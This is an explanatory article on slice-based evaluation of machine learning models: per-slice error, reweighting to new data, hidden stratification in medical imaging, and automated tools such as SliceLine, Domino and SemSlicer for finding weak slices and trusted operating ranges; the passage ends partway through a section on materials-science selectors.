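# Slice-based evaluation of machine learning models: mapping where performance can be trusted

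## What is a slice, and what does an average score hide?

Slice-based evaluation divides a machine learning model's test data into groups whose members have something in common and measures the model's error in each group, instead of reporting one score for the whole test set. It then relates the error to the features that define each group. The results show which inputs people can rely on the model for and give some basis for guessing how it will do on untested inputs. Versions of the method exist in chemistry, data mining, reliability engineering and medical imaging, mostly under different names.

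A machine learning model is a function that takes an input, such as a photograph, and returns a prediction, such as "pedestrian" or "no pedestrian". Its developers fit it to examples with known answers, called the training data. They then test it on examples they kept back, comparing each prediction with the true answer. The loss measures how bad a single prediction is. For a yes-or-no question, it is usually 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. For a numerical prediction, such as the energy of a crystal, *Identifying domains of applicability of machine learning models for materials science* (Sutton, Boley and colleagues, 2020) gives three common choices: the squared difference from the true value, the absolute difference, and the absolute difference divided by the size of the true value.

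Users want to know a model's expected error, which is its average loss over all the inputs it could meet, each weighted by how often it occurs. Computing this requires complete knowledge of those inputs, so evaluators estimate it with the test error, the average loss on the test examples. This is a fair estimate as long as the test examples are independent random draws from the same source as the inputs in use and played no part in building the model. Every test error therefore depends on a particular mix of inputs, which a reader cannot recover from the final percentage alone.

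A slice is a subset of the inputs whose members share a property, such as "photographs taken at night". Stanford AI Lab's *Discovering systematic errors with cross-modal embeddings* uses photographs of vintage cars as its example, and lists subgroup, subpopulation and stratum as synonyms. A slicing function is the rule that decides whether each example belongs to the slice. The rule may look up recorded information, such as the time on the camera's clock, or be a small program. In *Mandoline*, a method for estimating a model's performance on new data, Chen, Goel and colleagues (2021) describe a rule that picks out negated sentences by searching for the word "not". Rules like this are rough, since a sentence can be negative without a "not", and the slices they produce can overlap.

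The per-slice error is the model's average error on the examples in one slice. The trusted operating range is the region of inputs where the expected error stays below a limit the user chooses.

### Day and night

Suppose two models look for pedestrians in the same 1,000 photographs, 900 taken by day and 100 by night.

| | Day (900) | Night (100) | All 1,000 | Use that is half day, half night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
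| Model A | 10% (90 errors) | 10% (10 errors) | 10% | 10% |
| Model B | 5% (45 errors) | 55% (55 errors) | 10% | 30% |

Each model makes 100 errors, so each has a test error of 10%. At night, though, model B's error is 55%, which is worse than a coin toss. If the customer drives by night as often as by day, model A's error stays at 10%, but model B's rises to 30%, the average of its 5% daytime error and its 55% night error.

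Whether A is the better model depends on n, the share of night images in use. Model B's error is 5% plus 50% times n, which is below 10% whenever night makes up less than a tenth of the images. The trusted operating range also depends on the error limit. With a limit of 12%, A's range covers day and night, while B's covers only day. With a limit of 6%, A has no trusted range, but B can still work by day.

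The arithmetic generalises. Divide the inputs into slices that do not overlap and that together cover everything. Let e₁, e₂ and so on be the per-slice errors, and q₁, q₂ and so on the shares of the slices in actual use. Then

error in use = q₁e₁ + q₂e₂ + … + qₖeₖ

because the chance that an input falls in a given slice and goes wrong is the chance that it falls there times the chance of an error once it has. The ordinary test error is the same sum, with the test set's shares in place of the shares in use.

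Reliability engineers call the list of shares the operational profile. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers*, split the input space into small cells, estimate the model's reliability in each cell, and combine the estimates according to the profile. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021) applies the same calculation to a two-dimensional example with 250 by 250 cells, and carries the uncertainty of each cell's estimate into the total.

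An equivalent method, which statisticians call importance weighting, leaves the test set as it is but weights each example by its slice's share in use divided by that slice's share in the test set. A day image then counts as 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56, and a night image as 0.5/0.1, or 5. Model B's 45 day errors count as 25 and its 55 night errors as 275, which makes 300 in 1,000, the same 30%. Pollsters and epidemiologists adjust their samples in a similar way. The method doesn't require correct answers for the new data, only a count of how many new inputs fall into each slice.

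Weighting by the raw features of the inputs, without slices, can fail. Chen and colleagues show this with a small example in which the data have two features and only one affects the model's performance. The irrelevant feature lies between 0 and 1 in the old data and between −1 and 0 in the new. No old example resembles any new one on that feature, so every weight is zero and so is the estimated performance, regardless of the model. Weighting on the relevant feature alone removes the problem, and choosing slices is a way to specify which features are relevant. In their experiments on text and images, slices that fully captured the change between the old and new data reduced the error of the estimate by up to a factor of three compared with standard weighting. Rough, incomplete slices still reduced it by up to a factor of two.

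### When the inside of a slice changes

The formula applies the error measured on each slice of the test set to data from somewhere else. This is valid only if the inputs within each slice stay alike. For example, the night images in use must be of the same kinds, in the same proportions, as those in the test set. Chen and colleagues specify that the right answer for a given input must not change, and that every slice found in use must also appear in the test data. They also allow for "hidden" properties, which affect performance and change in frequency but which the user did not think to model. Any such property biases the estimate, and the bias cannot be detected from the calculation.

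*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) examined a model for a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays from 30,805 patients. One of the model's tasks was to detect pneumothorax, a collapsed lung. A radiologist who reviewed its mistakes noticed that many of the cases it missed had no chest drain, the tube doctors commonly use to treat the condition. The team then labelled the test images by hand and measured the model's AUC separately for cases with and without a drain. AUC is roughly the chance that the model scores a random image with the condition higher than a random image without it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The AUC was 0.87 for pneumothorax overall, 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without.

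Suppose a hospital wants to use this model to flag new arrivals. It treats "collapsed lung" as one slice and adjusts for how common the condition is among its patients. In the test set, 80% of the collapsed lungs had a drain, but hardly any would among new arrivals because nobody has treated them yet. The hospital should therefore plan for a score much nearer 0.77 than 0.87 on these untreated patients, whose condition can be fatal. Splitting the slice by whether patients have a drain corrects the estimate until some other unrecorded property shifts.

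A high error on one slice does not necessarily mean the model is defective. Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) show in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* that even the best possible model will generally perform differently on groups whose data differ. If everyone in one group has a 10% chance of a disease, everyone in another has a 40% chance, and no other information distinguishes people, the best yes-or-no prediction is "no" for everyone, which is wrong for 10% of the first group and 40% of the second. When features predict the outcome in the same way in both groups and only the mix of features differs, weighting the groups to a common mix removes the best model's performance gap. If the data came from a biased selection of people, interpreting either the raw or the weighted comparison reliably requires an explicit assumption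 about how the selection worked.

Overlapping slices add to the difficulty. *Subgroup evaluation to understand performance gaps in deep learning-based classification*, a study of mammograms, found that distorted breast tissue structure raised the risk of a missed abnormality even after allowing for breast density, race and age. Neither density nor race was significantly associated with misses. How much this matters depends on what the slices are for. Learning that no model could do better doesn't help a driver who needs an error below 12% at night, but an engineer about to spend a budget on more night photographs should first find out whether any model could do better.

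### Failures, limits and forecasts

People use slices for three purposes, which ask for different evidence.

Much of the work on slices aims to find failures. Stanford AI Lab ran its search tool, Domino, on a widely used image classifier and found signs that the classifier had trouble recognising racing cars and cars photographed from the inside. Whether such a weakness matters depends on the customer. A self-driving car company can accept a model that misses car interiors, but a Formula 1 broadcaster needs one that recognises racing cars. Developers also keep a fixed set of slices and rerun them on each new version to check whether performance has dropped on any of them. *Evaluating Machine Learning Models for Internet Network Security with Data Slices* describes this practice for a system that works out which organisation owns which machine on the internet. Slices used this way can be defined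 using the correct answers, as in "collapsed lungs without a drain", because the test set contains them.

Marking out where a model works is stricter, because the rule can use only what the user knows before the true answer is known. A list of failures is no substitute, since a region without known failures may be one that nobody has tested. Sutton and colleagues argue for marking out regions where a model works in materials science, where three models with nearly the same average error were reliable on different kinds of crystal. They point out that someone searching for new materials can choose which candidates to run the model on. The error that matters is then the error in the part of the field they will search, rather than the average over all possible candidates.

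The third purpose is to predict error where there are no test data. Reweighting is a mild form of this, since every slice has a measured error and only the proportions are new. If a slice has no test examples, its error has to be estimated another way, such as from a trend across neighbouring slices, and that estimate can be wrong. Morgan and Jacobs (2020), in *Opportunities and Challenges for Machine Learning in Materials Science*, describe a study of superconductors, materials that lose all electrical resistance when cold enough. Models fitted only to low-temperature superconductors, or only to high-temperature ones, predicted well within their own group but had essentially no ability to predict the other. Morgan and Jacobs propose defining a model's domain as the set of inputs for which its uncertainty is known to a desired precision, arguing that nobody can apply a limit on error without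 first knowing the error.

### Inside and outside the data

Interpolation is prediction inside the region that the training data fill, and extrapolation is prediction outside it. For example, a model whose only feature is temperature, trained on values from 0 to 30 degrees, interpolates at 20 and extrapolates at 45. With many features, "inside" needs a more careful definition. The usual geometric one is the convex hull, the smallest region without dents that contains all the training points. In two dimensions, it is the shape of a rubber band stretched around them.

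Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021) show in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* that this answer is useless for data such as images. For points spread evenly through a ball in d dimensions, a new point has a good chance of landing in the hull only if there are more than about 2^(d/2)/d training points, which is about eleven trillion in 100 dimensions. They found the same pattern in real photographs, using the features that a trained image network computes. With 10 of those features, about 90% of the test images in the ImageNet collection fell inside the hull of the training images. The share dropped to 26% with 20 features and about 1% with 30. Yet image models do well on such test sets, so being outside the hull does not by itself indicate that a model will perform poorly.

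A looser definition is more useful, in which a new input is "inside" if it is close to training examples in the representation space, the space of numerical features that describe each input. Distance-based limits on a model's use build on this idea, and whether they work depends on the choice of features.

"Out-of-distribution" means instead that the new inputs come from a different distribution than the training data. If 90% of a model's training photographs were taken by day and half the photographs it sees in use are taken at night, the use is out-of-distribution, even though every image could have come from the training set. *Learning to Extrapolate* (2023) calls this a "reweighted" shift and reserves "extrapolation" for "out-of-support" shift, in which inputs appear that the training distribution could not have produced, such as images from a thermal camera. The reweighting formula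 can account for the extra night images but not for the thermal ones, because there is no per-slice error for them. *To what extent should we trust AI models when they extrapolate?* (2022) notes that an input outside the hull need not be out-of-distribution, and gives the ImageNet test images as an example.

People have overrated their models by assuming that any group left out of training must be unlike the training data. In *Probing out-of-distribution generalization in machine learning for materials*, Li, Rubungo and colleagues (2024) set up more than 700 tests in which they removed a whole group of materials from training, such as all compounds of one element, and then tested on that group. By the usual standard, all of these tests are out-of-distribution. Models, including fairly simple ones, did well on most of them. The team found that most of the tests used materials from regions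 of the representation space that the remaining training data covered well. The tests that went badly consisted mainly of materials outside those regions.

### Where the idea came from

The oldest of these traditions with a formal rule book is in chemistry, where models have long been used to predict a molecule's properties, such as toxicity, from its structure. *The role of validation in establishing the scientific credibility of predictive toxicology* (Patterson, Whelan and Worth, 2021) reports that modellers introduced the "applicability domain" because they knew each model suits only a fairly narrow range of chemical classes. A workshop in Setubal, Portugal, proposed principles for judging such models in 2002, and the member countries of the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, agreed on a modified version in 2004. The third of the OECD's *Principles for the Validation, for Regulatory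 Purposes, of (Quantitative) Structure-Activity Relationship Models* (2004) is "a defined domain of applicability". An attached note does not specify how to define this domain and recommends further work. Regulators later found that approving the model was not enough, because a valid model can still give an unacceptable prediction. Under the OECD's *(Q)SAR Assessment Framework* (2023), the assessor therefore checks each substance against the domain.

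The search for slices comes from subgroup discovery, a data mining method. *Subgroup Discovery in Unstructured Data* (2022) defines it as searching a population for the subgroups that are statistically "most interesting" with respect to some property, usually those in which the property has the most unusual distribution. *Expert-Guided Subgroup Discovery* (2011) traces the method to two systems from the 1990s, Klösgen's EXPLORA, which worked on a single table of data, and Wrobel's MIDOS, which could search several linked tables. Neither was a tool for testing models, but if the property of interest is a model's loss, the same search returns slices with unusually high or low error, which is how Sutton and colleagues found their regions.

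In medical imaging, Oakden-Rayner and colleagues used the name "hidden stratification" for cases where one label covers several visually and clinically distinct groups that nobody has labelled separately. Besides chest X-rays, they examined a hip-fracture detector with an AUC of 0.994. It found 98.1% of all fractures, but only 90.0% of subtle ones and 91.1% of those in the neck of the thigh bone. Serious disease tends to be rarer than mild disease, so the cases that an average hides may well be the ones that matter most to patients.

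Standard practice in medicine is still to slice by whatever the records contain, such as age or sex. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) argues that this misses failures caused by properties of the image itself. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) notes that the failures that matter to doctors do not always match the information developers have. The chest drains were plainly visible in the X-rays, but a radiologist had to label the test images before the drains could be counted.

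## How are slices found?

Data are easiest to slice when they come in a table, with one row per example and one column per recorded feature, such as the hour, the weather or the type of camera. A column with a few distinct values already divides the rows into slices. A column of numbers first needs binning, which means cutting its range into intervals. *SliceLine* (Sagadeeva and Boehm, 2021) cuts each such column into ten intervals of equal width. *AutoSlicer* (Liu, Rosen and Suganthan G. C., 2022) also handles columns with too many distinct values, by keeping the most common ones and grouping the rest together. Binning can hide any weakness the model has with dark photographs. For example, six-hour bins put photographs taken at 7 pm in July, when it is still light, in the same slice as those taken at 11 pm.

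A model may perform well at night and in rain but fail on rainy nights, so a search has to try combinations of features too. For example, a table with ten features of five values each has 50 slices defined by a single condition. It has 1,125 slices defined by two conditions (45 pairs of features times 25 pairs of values) and 15,000 defined by three (120 sets of features times 125 sets of values). Allowing any number of conditions brings the total to 6¹⁰ − 1, or about 60 million, because each feature either takes one of its five values or is left unrestricted.

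The slices shrink as fast as their number grows. If 10,000 test examples are spread evenly over this table, one condition selects 2,000 of them, two select 400 and three select 80. A long search therefore compares many small groups, some of which will look bad by chance.

### Which combinations are in the data?

Before measuring any error, a tester can check which combinations of feature values occur in the dataset. Software testers do this because most software failures come from interactions between a small number of components. The t-way combinatorial coverage of a dataset is the number of different combinations of t feature values that occur in it, divided by the number that could validly occur. In the table above, a test set that contains 900 of the 1,125 pairs has a 2-way coverage of 80%.

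In *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, Cody, Lanus and colleagues (2022) compared two datasets by looking for combinations of feature values that occur in one but not the other. They trained a network to read handwritten digits on 9,000 upright images, then tested it on sets of 10,000 images rotated by 15 degrees, 30 degrees, and so on up to 90. They described each image by four features: the digit, whether that digit has a closed loop, the image's average brightness (grouped into four bins), and its position on a map of 25 regions. The map came from an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short list of numbers. Four features make six pairs per image, and an image counted as uncovered if at least one of its pairs never occurred among the upright images.

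| Rotation | Covered images | Accuracy on them | Uncovered images | Accuracy on them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15° | 9,839 | 96% | 161 | 81% |
| 45° | 8,317 | 49% | 1,683 | 18% |
| 90° | 6,848 | 21% | 3,152 | 9% |

The uncovered images were harder at every angle, so picking them is an easy way to build a demanding test set. But coverage does not guarantee a correct reading, since at 45 degrees the network misread half of the images whose feature pairs had all occurred in training. The result also depends on the choice of features. Without the map region, Cody and colleagues found no relation between combinatorial coverage and error, because rotating a digit hardly changes its loop or brightness. Two of the four features, the digit and its loop, depend on the right answer, so nobody could tell whether a new digit is covered without already knowing what it is.

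The evidence on choosing training data is weaker. A network trained on images at 0, 15 and 30 degrees left 232 of 30,000 new images uncovered and classified 85% of its covered images correctly. A network trained at 15 degrees alone left 1,337 uncovered and classified 75% of its covered images correctly. But the first network had 12,000 training images and the second had 9,000. The new images were also at 30, 45 and 60 degrees, so the first network had already been trained on one of the test angles. Extra training on only the uncovered images did not improve the upright-digit network's average accuracy.

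### Searching a table for weak slices

Unlike combinatorial coverage, SliceFinder uses the model's errors to search for slices. Chung, Whang and colleagues (2019) describe their tool in *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation*. The user chooses how many slices to find and a minimum effect size, a measure of how far the losses inside a slice differ from those outside it. SliceFinder groups numeric values into bins, then computes the effect size of every slice defined by one condition. It runs a statistical test on each slice above the minimum, starting with the largest. If a slice passes, SliceFinder reports it and adds no more conditions to it. It adds a second condition to the remaining slices and repeats the procedure, then moves on to three conditions, until it has found the requested number of slices.

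This order favours slices that are large and easy to describe, which suits an engineer who wants to know where to collect more data, but it can miss the worst slices. If "night" qualifies with an error of 30%, SliceFinder does not test "night and rain", where the error might be 80%. Sagadeeva and Boehm object to this rule and to stopping once the list is full, because the slices on the list are not guaranteed to be the worst in the table.

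Their own search, SliceLine, gives every slice a score and returns the highest. Write n for the number of test examples, |S| for the number in the slice, ē for the average loss on all examples and ē(S) for the average loss in the slice. Then

score = α × (ē(S)/ē − 1) − (1 − α) × (n/|S| − 1)

The first bracket measures how much worse the model performs on the slice than on average, and the second penalizes small slices. The user sets the balance between them with α, a number between 0 and 1. The whole dataset always scores 0, and SliceLine returns only slices that score above 0 and contain at least 32 examples or 1% of the data, whichever is more.

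Take 10,000 test examples with 1,000 errors, an average error of 10%. A small slice has 100 examples and 60 errors. A large one has 2,000 examples and 400 errors. The small slice's error is six times the average, and the large one's is twice the average. With α at 0.95, the value Sagadeeva and Boehm used in most of their experiments, the scores are

small slice: 0.95 × (6 − 1) − 0.05 × (100 − 1) = 4.75 − 4.95 = −0.20

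large slice: 0.95 × (2 − 1) − 0.05 × (5 − 1) = 0.95 − 0.20 = 0.75

SliceLine would report the large slice and drop the small one. With α at 0.99, the small slice scores 3.96 and the large one 0.95, so the small slice ranks first. The order changes at an α of about 0.96. A user who cares about rare disasters and one who wants to cut the total number of errors should therefore choose different values, and a small change in α can change which slices either of them sees. Values near 0.5 are useless. At exactly 0.5, a slice would need to contain more errors than the whole dataset to score above 0.

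Computing this score for 60 million combinations would take far too long on a large table. SliceLine avoids most of this work by using a slice's counts of examples and errors to set an upper bound on the score of every narrower slice within it. This works because adding a condition can raise or lower the error rate, but it can't increase either count. For example, "night and rain" can't contain more examples or more errors than "night".

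Suppose a slice in the dataset above has 1,500 examples and 60 errors. Any combination that includes its condition has at most 60 errors, and would score highest if all 60 fell into a slice of the minimum size, 100 examples. That is the small slice from before, which scores −0.20. No combination in the branch can score higher, so SliceLine skips the branch without looking at the data again. It does the same for every slice with 62 errors or fewer. This threshold rises as the search goes on. Once the list of results is full and its lowest score is 0.75, a slice needs more than 70 errors for its branch to be worth exploring. SliceLine computes a bound from each broader slice that contains a combination and uses the tightest one.

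The search is exact, meaning that no skipped slice could have made the list. On Adult, a standard table with 32,561 rows and 14 features, SliceLine ran out of candidates on its own after combinations of 12 features and never took more than 68 seconds. On a table of 192 million rows with about 76 million distinct feature values, only 209 of those values were common enough to meet the minimum slice size, and SliceLine searched combinations of up to six in under 45 minutes on a small cluster. Strongly correlated features make the search harder because slices stay large even with many conditions, and the bounds eliminate few candidates. Sagadeeva and Boehm had to stop at three or four conditions on such tables, so the guarantee there covers only slices with up to that many conditions.

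SliceLine works only for measures that are averages over single examples, such as error rate, which rules out the AUC that doctors use. AutoSlicer can handle AUC because it recomputes the measure on many random resamplings of the data and checks whether the slice's gap from the overall figure is larger than the resampling noise. To save time, it subdivides only the slices that came closest to significance without reaching it. On a census table, Liu and colleagues found 303 significant slices by checking all 63,861 candidates, which took 412,000 seconds of processor time. This guided search found 374 by checking 30,308 candidates in about 51,000 seconds. The slice counts are not strictly comparable, since the resampling is random and broad slices replace the narrower ones inside them. On two larger datasets, only the guided search finished within eight hours.

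An engineer won't read through three hundred weak slices, and testing tens of thousands of candidates at the usual significance threshold produces many false positives. With tabular data, each finding is still easy to state, because the conditions that define the slice also describe it.

### Images and text without recorded features

Photographs and text don't come with columns describing their content, such as whether a photograph shows a racing car or a chest drain. Yang, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *What Is Wrong with My Model?*, looked at the 20 most popular text projects on ZenoHub, a site for sharing model evaluations. They found 17 kinds of slice, nearly all of which came from existing labels or a few lines of code, such as the length of the text or whether a question begins with "what". Few of these match the reasons researchers usually give for a language model's mistakes, such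 as a need for real-world knowledge.

Domino (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022), the Stanford tool that flagged racing cars and car interiors, set the pattern for automatic searches of unlabelled data. It divides the search into three steps.

- **Embed.** A pair of networks, trained together on images and their captions, turns each image and each piece of text into a list of numbers in the same representation space. A photograph of a snowy road ends up near the words "a snowy road".
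- **Slice.** A mixture model sorts the images into overlapping clouds, each with its own centre and spread, and gives every image a probability of belonging to each cloud. Domino fits the clouds to the model's predictions and the true labels as well as to the positions of the images. Members of a cloud therefore tend to look alike and to share the same kind of mistake.
- **Describe.** Domino compares each slice with a large stock of candidate phrases. *CASPER* (2026), a paper on testing software built on language models, explains that the comparison uses cosine similarity, which measures how closely two lists of numbers point in the same direction.

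To find out how often this works, the team made 1,235 test cases with slices planted in known places, using photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity. In some, one subtype made up only 1% to 10% of its class. In others, they built in a misleading correlation, like the one between collapsed lungs and chest drains. In a third group, they mislabeled up to 30% of a subtype. Some cases used real trained models. Others used simulated predictions with random errors outside the planted slice, because a real model may have other weak spots, and finding one of those would not count as a success in the test.

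Domino found the planted slice in 36% of cases, while no earlier method exceeded 23%. It gave the slice's exact name in 35%. Success was measured by precision-at-10, the fraction of the tool's ten most confident picks for a slice that belong to the planted one. A tool can score perfectly by finding ten images out of five hundred. A high score therefore shows that the tool has found part of the slice, but gives little information about the slice's edges or the model's error across it. Domino's slicing functions also take the true label as an input, so as they stand they cannot define a trusted operating range.

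Newer methods have outperformed Domino on its own kind of test. Yu, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness*, object that a test with planted slices can only show whether a tool finds something that somebody has already labelled. They propose a measure of coherence, called compactness, that needs no such labels. It is the number of an example's nearest neighbours in the representation space that are in the same slice, averaged over the slice. If each member has eight of the others among its nearest neighbours, the slice has a compactness of 8, while a scattering of unrelated images scores close to 0. On a collection of celebrity portraits, compactness rose each time the team narrowed a group, for example from blond people to blond men. Variance, an ordinary measure of spread, sometimes rose when it should have fallen.

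Their search then looks for the slice with the best combination of loss and compactness. It gives each example a weight wᵢ between 0 and 1 and makes

Σ wᵢ × lossᵢ + λ × (links between the weighted examples)

as large as possible, while the weights may add up to no more than a fixed share of the dataset. The user picks that share and the balance λ, and the examples with the largest weights form the slice. The formula needs only a loss for each example, so it also works for object detectors, which Domino cannot handle. In a set of about 80,000 driving scenes, it returned a slice on which the detector's average precision for pedestrians, a score where 100% is perfect, was 54%, compared with 71% overall. The sample images from that slice all showed night scenes, although the search had no information about the time of day.

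Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) argue in *CB-SLICE* that Domino's descriptions can be plausible but wrong, because they come from an outside network that has no information about how the tested model reached its answer. Their method works on concept bottleneck models, which first predict a set of readable properties, such as "medium size" or "lake in the background", and then choose a label using only those properties. For the examples the model got wrong, CB-SLICE changes one property at a time to find the ones that most affect the final answer. It then groups the failures by the model's predictions for those properties and describes each group by the properties on which its members are most alike.

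One group consisted of land birds that the model had mistaken for water birds. The model had also got these birds' size wrong, and 94% of the birds marked "medium size" in the data were water birds. Most water birds in the dataset appear on water, but a watery background is not enough to explain the errors. The model correctly labelled about 80% of land birds on water, so a slice defined as "land birds on water" would consist mostly of images it gets right.

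| Planted or known weak slices | Domino, precision-at-10 | Newer method, precision-at-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading correlations (Yu and colleagues) | 36.2% | 47.4% |
| Rare subtypes (Yu and colleagues) | 52.5% | 61.1% |
| Wrong labels (Yu and colleagues) | 51.7% | 60.6% |
| Birds on unusual backgrounds (Konforti and colleagues) | 62% | 83% |
| Faces with unusual hair or make-up (Konforti and colleagues) | 64% | 84% |
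| Cats outdoors, dogs indoors (Konforti and colleagues) | 86% | 91% |
| Sums of two digits (Konforti and colleagues) | 41% | 100% |

The figures for CB-SLICE are for models whose two stages were trained together. When the stages were trained separately, an older method called GEORGE did as well as CB-SLICE on the cats and dogs. CB-SLICE can be used only on models with the two-stage design, and someone must supply labels for the properties. Because it groups only failures, the error rate inside its slices is always 100%. To get a per-slice error rate that could inform a decision, an engineer must search the full test set for examples that fit the same description and that the model classified correctly.

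Another way to improve on Domino is to have a person help with the search. In an example from *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wald and colleagues, 2025), GPT-5 wrongly answered that Montreal is further north than London, perhaps because it associates cold cities with the north. An active search would next propose a similar case, such as whether someone moving from Ulaanbaatar to Paris goes north or south. GPT-5 got that wrong too, and a human annotator would confirm that the two mistakes belong to the same slice. Each confirmation helps the search choose the next case.

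One experiment tested this on online comments that people had already sorted into groups, using the internal features of the language model Llama 3.1. A small network learned to recognise comments in the "disagree" group with 85.8% accuracy from 250 of the 12,504 available labels. Labels helped most on the comments the network was least certain about. Groups with a shared vocabulary, such as comments about women or Christians, needed a few hundred labels. With a simpler classifier, recognition of groups based on readers' reactions, such as "sad", barely improved with fewer than a thousand. High accuracy can be misleading here, since a rule that always answers "no" is right 80% of the time if the group contains a fifth of the comments. Because the groups were defined beforehand, the experiment measured how few labels people need to identify a slice they already recognise. It is still unknown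 whether the method finds failures nobody suspected.

### What people conclude from a slice

Except for those with built-in descriptions, these tools output a page of images, and the user has to work out what the images have in common. Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, tested whether users do this correctly. They trained an image model on everyday photographs and produced 60 slices for five kinds of object (aeroplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli). Twenty slices came from Domino, 20 came from a similar tool called PlaneSpot, and 20 were random selections of images in which the model had missed the object, to imitate an engineer looking through mistakes.

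Fifteen computer science students with some training in machine learning each looked at 12 slices without knowing where the slices came from. For each slice, they saw 20 images, described a group on which they thought the model did badly, such as "broccoli on pizza", and marked the images that fitted the description. This gave 180 hypotheses, three for each slice.

To check each hypothesis, the researchers then searched the photographs for images that matched the description, confirmed up to 40 by hand, and measured how often the model detected the object in them. They counted a hypothesis as correct if the model's accuracy on these images was at least 20 percentage points below its accuracy on the object in general. They found enough matching images for 136 of the 180 hypotheses.

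Of the beliefs people formed, 73% were correct for Domino, 49% for PlaneSpot and 35% for the random mistakes. Only the difference between Domino and the random mistakes was statistically significant. So Domino helped, but about a quarter of the beliefs people formed from its slices were wrong. The study used 15 participants, one dataset and one small model, so the exact percentages may not carry over to other settings.

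Developers of these tools had often judged a slice by whether its images shared an obvious theme. In this study, however, the number of images that fitted a user's hypothesis had almost no relation to whether the hypothesis was correct (a correlation of 0.08, where 1 is perfect). Among hypotheses that fitted at least 15 of the 20 images, 60% were correct, compared with 61% of all hypotheses from the two tools.

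Johnson and colleagues think the cause lies in what the tools search for. Suppose a detector misses stop signs in 10% of all photographs and also in 10% of the 400 that show snow, so snow makes no difference. The 40 snowy photographs it fails on look alike, and a tool that searches for groups of similar images with a high error rate may return 20 of them. The user sees these 20 failures and concludes that the model can't handle snow, although its error rate on all the snowy photographs is no higher than usual. A company that acted on that conclusion might collect snowy photographs it doesn't need, or keep a car off snowy roads where its detector works as well as it does elsewhere.

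Users also disagreed. Three people saw each Domino or PlaneSpot slice, and all three gave the same description for only 25% of the slices. For 30%, they gave three different descriptions. A discovered slice is therefore better treated as a source of hypotheses. Each hypothesis needs testing on all the examples that fit it, including those the model got right.

### Starting from the description

Finding all the examples that fit a description used to require paying people to read the data. Yang and colleagues built SemSlicer to do this with a language model. The user types a criterion, such as "location" for a set of hotel reviews, and SemSlicer turns it into a yes-or-no question, roughly "Is the text related to location?" It can also use a strong model to improve the wording and answer the question for eight sample texts. A smaller, cheaper model then answers the question for every text in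 the dataset, with the eight answered texts as examples. The question and the model together form a slicing function that needs no true labels, so it also works on new inputs. Searching for the word "location" found only 6% of the reviews that belonged in that slice, while a longer word list, which the team wrote after reading 30% of those reviews, found 65%.

Yang and colleagues tested SemSlicer on 26 slices whose members were already known, drawn from four datasets. They scored it by F1, which combines the share of returned texts that belong in the slice with the share of the slice's texts that were returned. The best fully automatic version averaged 71.6%, and a version in which a person edited the question averaged 75.9%. Scores varied widely between slices, with the automatic version scoring 94% on hotel reviews about price but 30% on comments that mention men, which made up 2.5% of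 their dataset. Some of the apparent mistakes may be errors in the human labels. The team reread 40 comments that, according to those labels, SemSlicer had wrongly included, and judged that 24 did belong.

Each slice of 6,000 comments cost between $0.26 and $1.70 without human help and up to $9.56 with it. Crowdworkers would have cost an estimated $432. These prices are for models from early 2024.

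Rough slices were good enough to reveal weak spots. Of the 26 slices, seven had significantly lower accuracy than their dataset as a whole. Testing on SemSlicer's version of the slices identified all seven, with one false alarm. Drawing a trusted operating range requires more accurate slices, because the size of the error matters. In 14 of the 26 slices, the accuracy measured on SemSlicer's version was within 3 percentage points of the accuracy on the true slice. The largest gap was almost 11 points, on remarks about restaurants in a set of only 196 hotel reviews. That gap would be too large for a user with a limit of 12% error.

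SemSlicer addresses the problem that Johnson and colleagues raised by gathering both successes and failures, but someone still has to think of the criterion. Other tools give that step to a language model too. According to *CASPER*, LADDER retrieves sentences about attributes that seem to contribute to the mistakes, a language model turns them into hypotheses about what the tested model relies on, and images that lack the attribute become the candidate slice. *GH-ESD* (2025), a method for tasks such as detecting objects within an image, scores how strongly each part of an image fits a hypothesis instead of making a yes-or-no judgment. It accepts the hypothesis only if the model's error rises steadily as the fit improves. Twenty hand-picked failures in the snow would not pass that test if the model did as well on other snow scenes as on scenes without snow.

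Even a person who knows what to look for may not describe it correctly at first. Yang and colleagues worked with a researcher who was studying how closely language models' judgements of social behaviour match those of different groups of people. The slice for "gender" was full of texts that merely contained words like "he" and "she". The researcher realised that the relevant texts were about imbalances of power, changed the criterion, and had three new slices seven minutes later. On texts about power imbalances related to age, the model's judgements matched those of millennials best and those of people over 40 much less closely, a pattern the researcher had not seen in the dataset as a whole.

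## How can the region where a model works well be stated as a rule?

Sutton and colleagues built a method for materials science that looks for regions where a model's error is low, whereas most slice searches look for high error. It returns a selector, a rule that joins simple inequalities with "and", such as "the crystal's repeating block holds at least 50 atoms, and the angle between its two longest sides is at most 99 degrees". Each inequality limits one feature, so a selector marks out a box with sides parallel to the axes. A chemist can check whether a candidate material lies in the box before running the model, and can design new candidates that fall inside it.

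### Coverage times improvement

The method is subgroup discovery with the model's loss as the property of interest. It searches for the selector with the highest impact:

impact = coverage × (average error on all examples − average error inside the region)

Suppose a model has an average error of 14 on 500 test materials, and the search compares three regions.

| Region | Materials | Coverage | Error inside | Impact |
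|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny | 10 | 2% | 2 | 0.02 × 12 = 0.24 |
| Medium | 220 | 44% | 8 | 0.44 × 6 = 2.64 |
| Large | 450 | 90% | 13 | 0.90 × 1 = 0.90 |

The tiny region has by far the lowest error, but its low coverage reduces the product. Sutton and colleagues want to favor larger regions because they are more likely to contain the material someone is looking for, and their low error is less likely to be luck.

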